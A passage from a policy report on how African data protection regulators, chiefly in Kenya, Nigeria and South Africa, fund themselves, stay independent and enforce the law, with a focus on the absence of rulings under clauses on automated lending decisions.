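| $400 million | $38,500 | $8 million | $556,000 |

South Africa's maximum fine is the highest of the three until turnover reaches about $28 million, above which Nigeria's is higher. The range is just as wide elsewhere. Somalia's law allows administrative penalties of up to $1 million, according to Raji and colleagues. Tech Hive Advisory reported that Mauritius's regulator warned the public early in 2026 of fines of up to 200,000 rupees (about $4,310).

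Juma and Faturoti criticise Kenya's limit because a company that profits from breaking the law can treat the fine as an operating cost. For example, the trader's lender would need about thirteen employees to give each refusal a real review. If each earned 50,000 shillings a month, the lender would save 7.8 million shillings a year by not hiring them, which is more than the maximum fine. The regulator might be able to fine it more than once, since section 63 sets the limit for "an infringement", but the section does not specify whether 600 refusals by the same software are one infringement or 600. Juma and Faturoti suggest a daily fine for continuing breaches.

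They also argue that the limit favours large companies, in reply to the defence that it protects small and medium-sized businesses from excessive costs. The arithmetic supports them. Under the 1% rule, a business with a turnover of 20 million shillings can already be fined at most 200,000. The 5 million limit reduces the maximum fine only for businesses with a turnover above 500 million, so Kenya could abolish it without exposing any small business to a larger fine.

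Juma and Faturoti prefer Nigeria's approach, which they think is less likely to punish companies too harshly or too lightly. It may still be harsh on a small company classed as of major importance. Such a company with revenue of ₦20 million could lose half of it to one fine.

Many of the laws that allow administrative sanctions also let the regulator order a controller to stop processing data, which may be a stronger sanction than a fine. For a digital lender that relies on automated scoring, even a short stoppage could cost more than 5 million shillings. Regulators in Malawi, Nigeria and Somalia can also make a controller account for the profits it made from a breach, which directly addresses the problem of controllers treating fines as an operating cost.

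### What Kenya's regulator has to spend

Kenya's data protection regulator had revenue of 866.7 million shillings (about $6.7 million) in the year to June 2025, according to the *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. That is about 16 shillings for each of the country's roughly 55 million people.

The government provided 810.3 million of this, or 93%. Controllers paid 57.2 million in registration fees during the year. Fines and penalties brought in 754,454 shillings, less than 0.1% of the cash the regulator received. Fines were therefore not a key source of funding for the Kenyan regulator that year, although Juma and Faturoti describe them as one for both the Kenyan and Nigerian regulators.

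Kenya's regulator has little financial reason to impose fines. Its budget depends on the government, which had contributed 857 million shillings the year before. Funding a regulator from fines would give it a reason to impose too many.

The accounts do not state how many staff the regulator has, but the auditor found that two employees with disabilities made up about 2% of the workforce, which implies a total of around 100. People made 2,071 complaints during the year, or about 20 per employee, including finance and communications staff. The regulator says it had resolved 1,988 of them by the end of June.

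It had much less capacity to look for problems that nobody had reported. It carried out 46 audits and inspections, 31 of them in the public sector. By January 2026 it had issued registration certificates to more than 15,000 entities, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. At 46 a year, it would need more than 300 years to visit them all. It could concentrate on the riskiest systems, but it fell short of its target of 50 audits, partly because some private organisations could not afford the accredited auditors who do the work. Audits that depend on the controller's ability to pay are a poor way to catch lenders that want to avoid them.

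The regulator also reviewed 76 impact assessments, which give it a chance to find problems with a system before the system is used to refuse anyone. The report does not include the number that involved automated decisions.

Some of the regulator's figures on its own work may be unreliable. The auditor checked the financial statements but gave no opinion on the accompanying performance figures. In these, the regulator lists 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices for the year in one place, and 16 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices in another.

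The 2025–2029 strategic plan of Kenya's regulator would cost 12.64 billion shillings, according to Kenya News Agency (2025). That is about 2.5 billion a year, nearly three times the regulator's revenue in 2024/25. Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan* puts the funding gap at 3.7 billion, but even the part the plan treats as funded would require the regulator's annual income to double.

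Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's data commissioner, said that the "resource envelope is becoming narrower" and that her office would look to industry, among others, to help fill the gap. The regulator is also reviewing its fees, according to Vellum's *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy*. Fees that every controller must pay are fairly safe, but money from voluntary partnerships is riskier because a company that helps fund the regulator's projects may also be the subject of a complaint.

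Juma and Faturoti write that Nigeria's data protection regulator is underfunded and receives money through sectoral regulators, and they worry that those bodies could use this to influence it. Tech Hive Advisory reported that Ghana's Data Protection Commission introduced new fees in February 2026 that rise with the size of the organisation. The fees apply to registration, training and sanctions for non-compliance.

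### Independence from government

Public bodies run some of the most important automated systems, including those that select households for benefits. All 20 laws in the study by Raji and colleagues apply to public bodies as well as companies, with exceptions for matters such as national security. A regulator is less likely to use its powers against public bodies if the government can cut its budget, give it instructions or dismiss its leaders.

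In Kenya, the president appoints the data commissioner after the Public Service Commission runs a competition for the post. The term is six years and cannot be renewed, so a commissioner cannot gain a second term by pleasing the government. Kassait took office on 16 November 2020, so her term was due to end in November 2026.

Juma and Faturoti consider Kenya's regulator fairly independent, partly because the National Assembly allocates its budget directly. In practice, the money arrives through the government department for ICT and the digital economy. Late payments by this route delayed the regulator's work in 2024/25, according to accounts published by the Office of the Auditor-General. The regulator lists promoting its own independence among its future commitments, which suggests it does not regard the matter as settled.

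Nigeria's regulator is less able to act alone. Its commissioner answers to a council, and Juma and Faturoti argue that the commissioner should chair the council and be able to overrule it. They also say that government policy pressures the regulator to favour economic growth and innovation over strict enforcement. The Nigerian and Kenyan Acts both let a minister issue directives to the regulator, which weakens any independence the Acts otherwise give it.

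South Africa's Act gives parliament a larger role. The president appoints the members of the Information Regulator on the National Assembly's recommendation, and the regulator is accountable to the Assembly. This makes it harder for one minister to control the regulator, though a party with a large majority could still have considerable influence over appointments.

Putting the regulator inside an existing agency, as Rwanda and Zimbabwe have done, saves the cost of building a new one, but it can create a conflict of interest. A telecommunications authority that wants mobile-money services to grow, for example, may be reluctant to act against companies that use mobile-money records to score borrowers.

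### Could the staff examine an algorithm?

Kenya's regulator has senior staff with technical training. Oscar Otieno, who leads complaints, investigations and enforcement, has a degree in computer science and is a certified information systems auditor, according to the profiles in the Office of the Auditor-General's report. John Walubengo, who leads compliance, studied mathematics and business IT. He and the head of ICT are also certified information systems auditors.

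Someone with those skills can use the lender's logs to check whether its employee really reviewed the refusals, without understanding the scoring model.

Finding out why the trader lost points takes other skills. An investigator would need access to the model, or at least a way to submit test applications. She could then change one detail at a time, such as the unpaid debt, and see how the score changed. To test for discrimination against people with poor sight, she would also need to know enough statistics to separate the effect of screen-reader habits from that of income or repayment history.

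The regulator's annual report does not indicate that it did work of this kind. The equipment and software it lists, such as firewall licences and HDMI cables, are what any office needs. Its ICT training for 73 employees was a three-day event on Office 365 and internal policies. The report profiles only managers, so the regulator may have junior staff with a background in data science. The regulator names staff retention as a major risk because industry is competing for data protection experts. People who can test credit models are likely to be even harder to keep. The regulator also plans a "sandbox" for testing new technologies, which might give its staff some practice.

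Regulators can also bring in outside experts. Raji and colleagues found that Nigeria, Somalia and Zambia let them license private firms to provide compliance services. This widens the pool of people who can examine a system, but if the controller chooses and pays the firm, the firm has an incentive to report fewer problems. The same researchers note that investigations are slow when expertise is scarce. South Africa's regulator took about two years to issue an enforcement notice to TransUnion, a credit bureau, after security breaches that came to light in March 2022.

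### Regulators created late, and one dissolved

A law can exist for years before anyone enforces it. Comoros still had no authority four years after passing its law, and Angola's regulator took office eight years after the country passed its law. The Republic of Congo had adopted its law by 2020, but the government named the leaders of its data protection commission only in a decree of 31 December 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Until a regulator is in place, individuals may still be able to go to court, but they have no regulator to investigate for them.

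The number of regulators has mostly grown. Tech Hive Advisory reported that the continent's network of data protection authorities admitted Malawi, Guinea, Togo and Madagascar in 2026. Some established regulators are struggling to keep up with paperwork. Mali's regulator held a special five-day session that year to deal with outstanding declarations and requests for authorisation.

In Niger, by contrast, the president, General Abdourahamane Tiani, signed a decree on 8 June 2026 abolishing the data protection authority, known as the HAPDP. The authority was still active in January, when it attended a meeting of Moroccan and Sahelian regulators in Marrakech, according to a statement by the Moroccan regulator, CNDP (2026).

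The decree abolished nine bodies, including the water and transport regulators and an inspectorate of public administration, as Benin Web TV's *Niger* (2026) reported. It was not aimed at data protection in particular; Nigerdiaspora's *Réorganisation de l'État* (2026) describes its purpose as reducing overlap between institutions and making better use of public money. The heads of the nine bodies lost their posts at once. Seconded officials returned to their old departments, the contracts of auxiliary staff ended, and the finance ministry took over the property. Any expertise the HAPDP had built up is therefore likely to be scattered.

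Niger's data protection law remains in force, but the justice and interior ministries have taken over the functions of the regulator, the HAPDP. Oversight has lost independence more than legal powers, although the HAPDP was always close to the government. An amendment, République du Niger's *Loi n° 2023-31 modifiant la loi n° 2022-59* (2023), attached it to the Presidency while still describing it as an independent administrative authority.

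The decree also appears to conflict with the Malabo Convention, which Niger has ratified and which requires each member state to have an independent data protection authority. No continental body exists to enforce that requirement. A person who objects to how the police have used her data may now have to complain to the interior ministry, which runs the police.

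## Regulators' decisions in Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya and Nigeria both ban most decisions made by software alone, and both have data protection regulators that fine companies. But neither regulator is known to have issued a ruling under that ban. The cases they announce are about debt collectors' messages, marketing, photographs and data sent abroad.

### How many Kenyan complaints end in a ruling

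In June 2025 Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) entered its handling of complaints for an award from the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of data protection regulators. According to its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the ODPC had received 7,611 complaints by 31 May 2025 and resolved 7,497 (98.5%). It had issued far fewer *determinations*, which are its written rulings on complaints.

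Two other sets of totals show the trend. *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (Wakoba, 2026) covers the regulator's earlier planning period, and *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (Dawan Africa, 2026) gives figures up to January 2026.

| | Earlier planning period | To 31 May 2025 | To January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 6,817 | 7,611 | 9,061 |
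| Determinations | 195 | 247 | 357 |
| Determinations as a share of complaints | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Enforcement notices | 100 | 112 | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| Compensation orders | not given | 134 | 184 |
| Settled through mediation or similar | not given | 52 | 84 |

About one complaint in 25 has therefore led to a determination. The share that ends in a published ruling is lower if the regulator leaves any determinations off its website. Wakoba still gave the number of complaints as 9,061 when the data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, left office in November 2026.

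The share may be slightly too low, because one determination can cover several people. DataHub (2026), a weekly digest of the regulator's rulings, lists a case in which 13 people complained about a flower company, Bohemian Flowers, and won 50,000 shillings each. But even if every determination up to May 2025 had resolved three complaints, nine in ten complaints would have ended without a determination.

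The regulator counted 7,497 complaints as resolved by May 2025, but only 299 of them ended in a determination or a mediated settlement. The entry form does not show what happened to the other 7,200 or so. Kassait told a reporter in November 2026, according to allAfrica, that her office first checks whether a complaint falls within its mandate, so it probably turned many away at that stage. In other cases the company may have fixed the problem once the regulator wrote to it, or the complainant may have given up.

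Fines are even rarer. The regulator has issued 20 penalty notices for 9,061 complaints, about one for every 450, and the number of notices rose by only one between May 2025 and January 2026. Kassait said her office considers how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the organisation had offended before and whether it had put things right. The regulator orders compensation much more often, but the legal basis for those orders is now in doubt. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a High Court judge, in a case about a clinic's cameras, said the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages.

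### What people complain about when they complain about lenders

In the best-known Kenyan case against a digital lender, the regulator fined Mulla Pride, which ran the loan apps KeCredit and Faircash, 2.975 million shillings in September 2023. The company had obtained people's names and phone numbers from third parties and used them for threatening calls and messages about loans. The same round of fines included a school, and in its award entry the regulator describes the breaches in that round as processing data without consent and failing to notify people properly.

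Many people who complain about loan apps never borrowed anything. The app copies a borrower's contact list, and the lender calls her relatives and colleagues when she falls behind on payments. Others learn that a borrower named them as a guarantor without asking when they receive a demand for money. The regulator's guidance for lenders gives the example of a fictional lender, Happy Loans, that adds a borrower's contacts to a WhatsApp group.

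More recent cases follow the same lines:

- **Fingrow Capital.** CIPIT's *Kennedy Omondi Ochieng Vs Fingrow Capital Limited* summarises a complaint of November 2024. After a conversation about repayment, the lender's general manager emailed a borrower's financial details to a bank's customer service address, where many employees could read them. The details included his payslips and his guarantors' identity numbers.
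- **Platinum Credit.** The complainant in a 2025 case objected that the lender had used his data for direct marketing without consent, according to a blog summary, *On lawful obtainance and processign of personal data and breach* (2026).
- **Tumacash.** In March 2026 the regulator ruled on a man's complaint that this lender kept demanding repayment of a loan he had never taken.

The ODPC's ruling in *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit T/A Tumacash Limited* shows how the regulator builds such a case. Maina complained on 10 December 2025. Six weeks later, the regulator wrote to the lender to ask how it had obtained his data and whether he had consented to its use. The lender did not reply. The regulator treated Maina's account as undisputed and reasoned that sending repayment messages requires processing personal data. It then found that the lender had not shown that this processing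 was lawful, as section 25 of the Act requires.

Maina had asked for compensation and for the lender to delete his data. The regulator found the lender liable and issued an enforcement notice. It said it was issuing the notice because the lender had not replied to its letter.

An automated decision may well have led to this dispute. If somebody applied for a loan with Maina's phone number, the lender's software may have accepted Maina as the borrower without anyone checking. The ruling does not examine how the loan came to be in his name. Maina did not ask about it, and in its letter the regulator asked instead about consent and the source of the data.

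These complaints all arise from collecting debts, disclosing data or selling more loans. Automated-decision clauses matter most at an earlier stage, when the lender scores an applicant and accepts or refuses her. If the software refuses her, she owes nothing, so no debt collector will call her or her relatives, and she will not appear in this kind of case.

### Looking for section 35 in the rulings

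The full texts of three determinations from March and April 2026 do not mention section 35, Kenya's clause on automated decisions. These three came from leads on recent cases and are not a random sample. Summaries of two older cases list the sections involved, and section 35 is not among them.

| Case | What the person complained of | Provisions the regulator considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
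| Maina v Tumacash, March 2026 | Demands to repay a loan he denied taking | Section 25 (lawful and fair processing) | Liable; enforcement notice |
| Tanyassis v Bluesky Drycleaners, March 2026 | Three years of promotional texts, despite his request to stop | Sections 26 (right to object) and 37 (commercial use) | Liable; enforcement notice |
| Waithira v LOLC Kenya Microfinance Bank, April 2026 | Public notices on Facebook about a former employee | Sections 25, 30 (lawful grounds) and 61 (obstruction) | Liable; order to erase; prosecution recommended |
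| Alston v Liquid Telecommunications, November 2025 (summary) | Recording his data without consent and not erasing it | Sections 26 (right to be informed) and 40 (erasure) | 700,000 shillings in compensation |
| Keya v KCB Bank, November 2023 (summary) | A dispute over a bank credit facility | Sections 25 and 26 | No violation |

The source for the Liquid case is allAfrica, and the source for the KCB case is a summary by MZIZI Africa. In the ODPC's dry-cleaning case, *Clavers Lemein Tanyassis versus Bluesky Drycleaners*, "section 37" means Kenya's rule on using personal data for commercial purposes, not section 37 of Nigeria's Act, which covers automated decisions.

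Three full rulings out of 357 are weak evidence that the regulator has never applied section 35. If it had applied the section in one ruling out of every five, three rulings picked at random would still miss all of those about half the time. If it had done so in one ruling out of 100, they would miss it 97% of the time. Only a review of all 357 rulings could show that none applied section 35.

Broader descriptions of the regulator's rulings make it more likely that such cases are at least rare. Clyde & Co's *The Data Protection Commissioner's Strict Pursuit of Personal Data Processing Claims* (2025), a law firm's review, covers matters such as photographs, the right to erasure and children's data, including a school's use of a child in an advertisement. DataHub's two digests from early 2026 cover ten determinations in total, on subjects ranging from healthcare and horticulture to a landlord-tenant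 dispute. Two involve financial technology companies, one of them Incredo Finance, so these would be the first rulings to check.

The cases the regulator chose for its award entries also suggest that it has not yet ruled on automated decisions, since a first ruling would have been an obvious case to mention to other regulators. Its 2025 entry featured the school, the lender, a phone company that put a customer's photograph on Instagram, and the regulator's action against Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises. For 2026 it chose a joint case with Uganda's regulator about a bank customer who received a stranger's statements, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Award entries*.

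### The guidance note for digital lenders

Kenya's regulator, the ODPC, could have told lenders about section 35 without waiting for a complaint, but its guidance for them never cites the section. It published the 58-page *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* in December 2023, three months after fining Mulla Pride. The chapter on borrowers' rights has seven headings, covering the rights to be informed, to see one's data, to object, to have data corrected or erased, to have false data deleted, to restrict processing and to move data to another lender, but none for automated decisions.

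The subject does come up in three places. Before a customer signs up, a lender should tell her "to what extent there will be automated decision-making or profiling". When a lender asks for consent to market a new product, it should mention whether it will use the data for automated decisions. The third place is a checklist at the back, where lenders tick "yes" or "no" to two questions:

1. If the lender relies on consent for an automated decision with a significant effect, has it collected *explicit* consent?
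2. If it relies on a contract or explicit consent, does it have procedures for people to obtain human intervention and contest the decision?

Both questions are close to Article 22 of the GDPR, and the regulator probably adapted them from a European checklist. They leave out the written notice and the right to reconsideration in section 35. A lender could answer "yes" to both and still send refused applicants only a text saying they are not eligible.

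The omission matters because the note discusses credit scoring in some detail, but only the data that go into the score, not who or what makes the decision. The regulator describes how lenders score people on phone use, social media and past transactions, and pay out loans within minutes. It advises lenders that mobile-money messages and mobile banking history may be enough to judge creditworthiness, and tells them not to collect borrowers' contact lists. It also explains how a borrower can correct a repayment record that wrongly shows arrears, and warns that inaccurate data can lead to a refusal of credit.

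The note is also vague about impact assessments, which it says are mandatory only if processing is "likely to result in a high risk". Regulation 22 is more definite, so a lender that reads only the note might wrongly conclude that its scoring model does not need an assessment.

The regulator has since filled much of the gap with its July 2026 *AI Guidance Note*, which has a separate heading on the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But the three full determinations above came earlier, in March and April 2026. For two and a half years, lenders and borrowers who consulted the regulator's advice on digital credit would have learned very little about section 35.

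### Nigeria's large fines

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission mostly announces its cases through press statements, which name the company and the fine but contain less reasoning than a Kenyan determination. It has no comparable public series of rulings, so there is no Nigerian figure to compare with Kenya's 3.9%.

In July 2025 the Commission fined MultiChoice Nigeria, the pay-television company behind DStv, about ₦766 million (roughly $500,000). It had begun investigating the company in 2024 over suspected breaches of subscribers' privacy and suspected unlawful transfers of Nigerians' data abroad. The Commission called the company's data processing intrusive, unfair and disproportionate, and said it also affected people who were not subscribers. None of these grounds concerned decisions made by software. A year earlier the Commission had fined Fidelity Bank ₦555.8 million in a case that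 began with a complaint that an account had been opened with someone's data without proper consent.

The Meta cases are easy to confuse, because two Nigerian regulators fined the same company within seven months.

| | Consumer regulator | Data protection regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Nigeria Data Protection Commission |
| Date | July 2024 | February 2025 |
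| Amount | $220 million | $32.8 million |
| Main subject | WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy, abuse of market power and worse treatment of Nigerians than of users elsewhere | Behavioural advertising without consent, data about non-users and transfers abroad |

Nigeria's consumer regulator imposed the larger fine, $220 million, mainly under competition and consumer law, although the data protection regulator took part in the investigation. The fine shows what the consumer regulator can do to a large company, but it is weak evidence of how the Data Protection Act works. Adding it to the Commission's total would make the data regulator look several times more forceful than it is.

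The smaller Meta case has come closer to section 37 than any other major Nigerian action. Behavioural advertising depends on profiling, because software uses a person's activity to predict which advertisements will interest her. But section 37 applies only if a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and choosing between an advertisement for shoes and one for phones hardly qualifies. An advertisement for high-interest loans aimed at people in debt would be a stronger example. The Commission based its announced case on consent, so it did not have to show that the advertising had such an effect. Meta went to court, and the two sides later moved to settle.

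Nigerian regulators acted against loan apps before the Act was passed. In August 2021 the government's information technology agency, which supervised data protection at the time, fined Soko Lending ₦10 million after it sent messages about unpaid loans to people in borrowers' contact lists. The consumer regulator then took the lead against abusive lenders, and the Data Protection Commission announced its own investigation of digital loan operators in spring 2026. That investigation could cover credit scoring if the Commission examines how the apps choose borrowers, but it will be limited to the use of contact lists if it follows the Soko case.

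The Commission has also begun to check whole industries for compliance. In August 2025 it sent notices to more than 1,300 organisations, including banks, insurers, pension companies and gaming companies. They had 21 days to prove that they had filed their audit returns, appointed a data protection officer and taken security measures. None of these items shows whether an organisation uses software to turn people down. But the Commission now also requires organisations that use AI to file the limits they set for it, so it could ask for those in future notices.

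No Nigerian case under section 37 appears in these sources. This finding is weaker than the one for Kenya, because the sources cover only Nigerian cases that attracted publicity. A Nigerian bank could have changed how it handles automated refusals after a letter from the Commission, and the public might never have heard of it.

### Why the cases are missing

The low awareness of the law that Juma and Faturoti described, which is the usual explanation, accounts for only part of the gap, because 9,061 Kenyan complaints show that many people do know they can complain. People complain about what they can see, such as a collector's message, a photograph on Facebook or a stranger's bank statement. A refused applicant sees only the refusal and cannot tell from it whether a loan officer or a program made the decision.

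Section 35's written notice was supposed to solve this, but no published figure shows how many lenders send it. The regulator could find out cheaply by applying for small loans from the main apps and checking whether each refusal comes with the notice.

Breaches of the other sections are also easier to prove. Tanyassis needed only screenshots to show that the dry cleaner kept texting him. Maina needed even less, because the lender stayed silent and the regulator put the burden of justifying the messages on it. A refused applicant would have to prove that software alone made the decision and that the refusal affected her significantly. The lender would then argue that the contract made automation necessary.

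If the regulator treated a lender's silence under section 35 as it did in Maina's case, a loan applicant who alleged that software alone had refused her could win without seeing the lender's code. That approach might work well against small lenders, some of which evidently ignore the regulator's letters. LOLC, a microfinance bank, did so in the ODPC case *Peter Macharia Waithira versus LOLC Kenya Microfinance Bank Limited*, and the regulator recommended prosecuting its directors for obstruction. But a lender with a lawyer would reply that an employee had confirmed the refusal, and the regulator would then have to investigate.

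The 90-day limit on rulings makes an investigation of that kind difficult. The regulator already took between 89 and 92 days over each of the three rulings, and much of that time passed before it contacted the company. In LOLC's case, it sent its letter 60 days after the complaint and ruled 29 days later. That is enough time to look at a Facebook post, but very little to obtain a lender's logs, work out whether anyone really reviewed the refusals and test a scoring model.

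A lack of technical skill would make this worse, but it is less convincing as the main cause. If it were the main cause, there should be complaints from applicants about automated refusals that the regulator could not resolve, and no such complaints are visible. The regulator can also take on some technical work when a case is important enough. Wakoba reports that in January 2026 it checked for itself that Worldcoin's operator had deleted Kenyans' biometric data. Testing a credit model is a different job from checking a deletion, though, and skills may become the main obstacle once people start to complain.

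Section 35 cases may also exist among the thousands of complaints that ended without a determination. A lender that receives the regulator's letter might have an employee reconsider the application, which would close the matter and leave no decision to publish. The regulator's staff may also have turned away complaints about refused loans as matters for the central bank. Kenya's regulator could settle the question by publishing how many complaints it receives under each section of the Act. Unpublished cases are more likely in Nigeria, where most outcomes become public only if the Commission issues a statement.

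The absence of complaints about reconsidered refusals suggests that Kenyan lenders are not sending the notices, or that few people act on them. If lenders had been sending notices and reconsidering refusals since the Act took effect, some applicants would have been unhappy with the second decision and complained. Some lenders may be complying, which would explain a low number of violations but not the absence of these complaints.

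The most likely explanation for Kenya is therefore that refused applicants do not learn that software made the decision, and that those who complain have easier grounds available. More public education about data rights would do little about either problem. The regulator would have to look for automated refusals itself, and it already has the power to act without a complaint, which it used against Worldcoin. It could begin to gather evidence by adding one question to its standard letter to lenders, on whether a person took part in the decision.

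## Regulators' decisions in South Africa, and approval in advance elsewhere

South Africa's Information Regulator can usually fine an organisation only for failing to correct a breach of the law in time. It has fined government departments, a laboratory company and a bank, but none of its published notices appears to apply section 71, which covers automated decisions. South Africa and several other African countries also require controllers to get approval before they start certain kinds of processing, so a regulator can examine a system before it is used to refuse anyone.

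### From complaint to fine in South Africa

A case normally goes through these steps:

1. Someone complains, or the regulator opens an assessment on its own initiative.
2. The regulator investigates. It can try to settle the matter or refer it to its Enforcement Committee, which reports back with findings.
3. If the regulator finds a breach, it issues an enforcement notice setting out what the organisation must do and by when. The organisation has about a month to appeal.
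4. An organisation that misses the deadline commits an offence, and the regulator may send it an infringement notice, which imposes a fine.
5. The organisation then has 30 days to pay, arrange to pay in instalments or choose a criminal trial, as the Information Regulator (2025) explained when it fined the education department.
6. If it does none of these, the regulator can ask the High Court to turn the fine into a court order.

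Two features of this process could help someone who is refused a loan. South Africa's Act lets "any person" complain about a breach of someone else's rights, so a consumer group could act for applicants who do not know that software rejected them. However, the regulator may drop a complaint if the complainant has too little personal interest in the matter. The regulator can also compel witnesses and records in the same way as the High Court, so it could demand a lender's logs instead of relying on what the applicant can prove.

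A case against Blouberg, a rural municipality, went through every step. The municipality had put an employee's personal information on its website. It took the information down but did not comply with the enforcement notice in time, and then did not pay a fine of R500,000. The Information Regulator (2026) reported that in April 2026 a judge confirmed the fine but halved it because the breach affected one person, the municipality had removed the information and it had not broken the law before.

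The regulator's first fine was against the justice department, after a ransomware attack in September 2021. The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notice in Terms of Section 95* (2023) found that the department had let the licences for its antivirus, intrusion-detection and monitoring software expire in 2020. The attacker reached about 1,204 files. The notice, dated 9 May 2023, gave the department 31 days to renew the licences, report the attack to the police and discipline the officials responsible. The regulator fined the department R5 million on 3 July, according to Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA)*.

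### Why the regulator wants to end the grace period

If the justice department had met its deadline, it would have paid nothing. Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the regulator, told journalists that public bodies tend to comply within the time allowed, and "once they comply, we cannot move forward with the fine". *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that she called this grace period the weakness in the Act. She was talking about public bodies, but *Information Regulator ramps up enforcement* (2026), the law firm Michalsons' account of the same briefing, describes the rule as applying to responsible parties generally.

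The grace period gives a private lender little financial reason to obey section 71 before it receives a notice. A lender whose software refuses applicants without giving them the information they need to respond saves the cost of complying until the regulator finds out. It might then have 90 days to change its practice, and if it does so in time, it pays no fine for the earlier refusals.

Those applicants might still benefit from the notice. In a case about a college, the regulator ordered a written apology to the people affected, so it could presumably also order a lender to reconsider past refusals.

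The regulator is considering asking Parliament to allow immediate fines, according to Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026). Organisations could then be fined for a first breach, but the change would not make them pay. The regulator's two largest fines were against departments that had missed deadlines, and neither department has paid.

| Organisation | Fine | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
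| Justice department | R5 million | In dispute |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | Before the courts |
| Blouberg municipality | R500,000, reduced to R250,000 | Regulator is trying to recover it |
| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Paid |
| FT Rams Consulting | R100,000 | Regulator is still processing it |
| First National Bank | R1 million | Announced in October 2026 |

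The positions come from Mzekandaba and BusinessTech's *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa*. Excluding the recent fine on the bank, organisations have paid R200,000 of about R10.5 million in fines, roughly 2%. Some press reports also list TransUnion, the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem and the police among those fined. The regulator did not mention them when it went through its fines in September, so they have probably received only enforcement notices.

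### The fine on First National Bank

On 26 October 2026, the regulator announced an enforcement notice and a R1 million fine against First National Bank (FNB) at the same time, without a grace period (Mzekandaba, 2026, *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*). A fault in the bank's app had exposed the details of 88 home-loan applicants to 696 people, and a customer who noticed it told the regulator.

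The regulator could skip the waiting period because section 105 makes some failures to protect account numbers offences in themselves. The app had exposed the account numbers of nine of the 88 applicants. The regulator found that the bank should have known of the risk and that the exposure was likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

This shortcut would rarely work for automated decisions. A lender that lets software refuse people loans may breach section 71 without mishandling anyone's account number, and a breach of section 71 is not an offence in itself under the Act's list of penalties, in the copy hosted by ICT Policy Africa. The regulator would have to issue an enforcement notice and wait to see whether the lender complied.

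The FNB case concerned who could see the home-loan applications, not how the bank decided them. FNB's parent, FirstRand Bank, attests to following the banking industry's code of conduct, according to the Banking Association South Africa (2026). An applicant who believed that software had turned her down might therefore have to rely on that code and its complaints procedure instead of section 71.

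### Has the regulator applied section 71?

The regulator could enforce section 71 through its existing procedure. The standard form for an enforcement notice already has a line for "non-compliance with obligations regarding automated decision making". In its notice to the justice department, the regulator marked two other lines, for breaching the general conditions of lawful processing and for failing to report a security breach.

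The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* page listed seven notices under the data protection law in October 2026, before the regulator added FNB's. Four of the eight have clearly different grounds:

- **The justice department** had inadequate security and did not report the attack.
- **FT Rams Consulting** sent a man repeated marketing emails without his consent. The Information Regulator (2024) gave the company 90 days to comply with most of its orders.
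- **WhatsApp** had a privacy policy that broke seven sections of the Act, none of them section 71, according to the news site Joburg ETC.
- **Central Johannesburg TVET College** emailed reports on employees' qualifications and criminal records to their colleagues by mistake. The Information Regulator (2026) overruled its own Enforcement Committee, which had found the sharing compatible with the purpose for which the college collected the information.

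The education department's case is about publishing examination results, and FNB's is about security. That leaves the notices to the police and Dis-Chem, which would be the first to check for a definite answer. The page also omits a notice to the South African Bureau of Standards. Werksmans describes that notice as dealing with matters such as excessive data collection, poor consent procedures and weak security. The regulator has therefore very likely never issued a notice under section 71.

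Security cases are common partly because organisations must report their own security breaches, whereas the Act does not require them to report that they have started using software to refuse customers. The regulator has received more than 8,000 breach reports since its enforcement powers began in July 2021. It also received more than 3,800 complaints last year, about a tenth of them on direct marketing. Michalsons lists Standard Bank and the Land Bank among the organisations now under investigation but does not mention automated lending.

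### The 2026 compliance checks

The regulator has also begun to check organisations that nobody has complained about. Early in 2026 it sent selected organisations formal notices requiring them to show that they comply with the Act. The organisations had 14 days to submit a report, according to Tech Hive Advisory, and the regulator warned that it might then visit their premises.

According to Bowmans' *South Africa*, the report must include the number of complaints and security breaches in the latest financial year and, where relevant, an account of direct marketing. A lender could provide all of this without revealing that it uses software to refuse applicants.

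Still, these checks suit section 71 better than waiting for complaints. The regulator could ask each lender how many applications its software refused last year, how many of those refusals an employee changed, and what the lender told the applicants. A lender should be able to answer from its records within 14 days, and an inspector could then compare the answers with the logs.

### What controllers file for approval

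Prior authorisation reverses the order of events. The controller must describe its processing to the regulator and wait for an answer before it begins.

South Africa requires approval in advance for credit reporting, some uses of identity numbers and other unique identifiers, checks on people's criminal records or misconduct on behalf of third parties, and some transfers of sensitive or children's data abroad. Under the Information Regulator's *Guidance Note on Application for Prior Authorisation* (2024), applicants must state why the processing is necessary, roughly how many people it affects, whether staff have had privacy training and whether the organisation has suffered a recent security breach. They must also show how they meet the Act's eight general conditions, which include accuracy, security and openness.

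The regulator's staff review the application and have four weeks to say whether they will investigate further. The applicant may not start the processing until the staff finish that investigation or tell the applicant there won't be one. The regulator may approve the application only if it is satisfied that the processing meets all eight conditions, so it could refuse a credit bureau that has no reliable way to correct wrong records.

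But section 71 is not one of the eight conditions. The guidance has no questions about how applicants calculate a score or whether a person makes the final decision. A company could therefore get approval for a scoring system without telling the regulator that lenders make decisions based on the score alone. Banks that follow the banking code should be exempt from applying.

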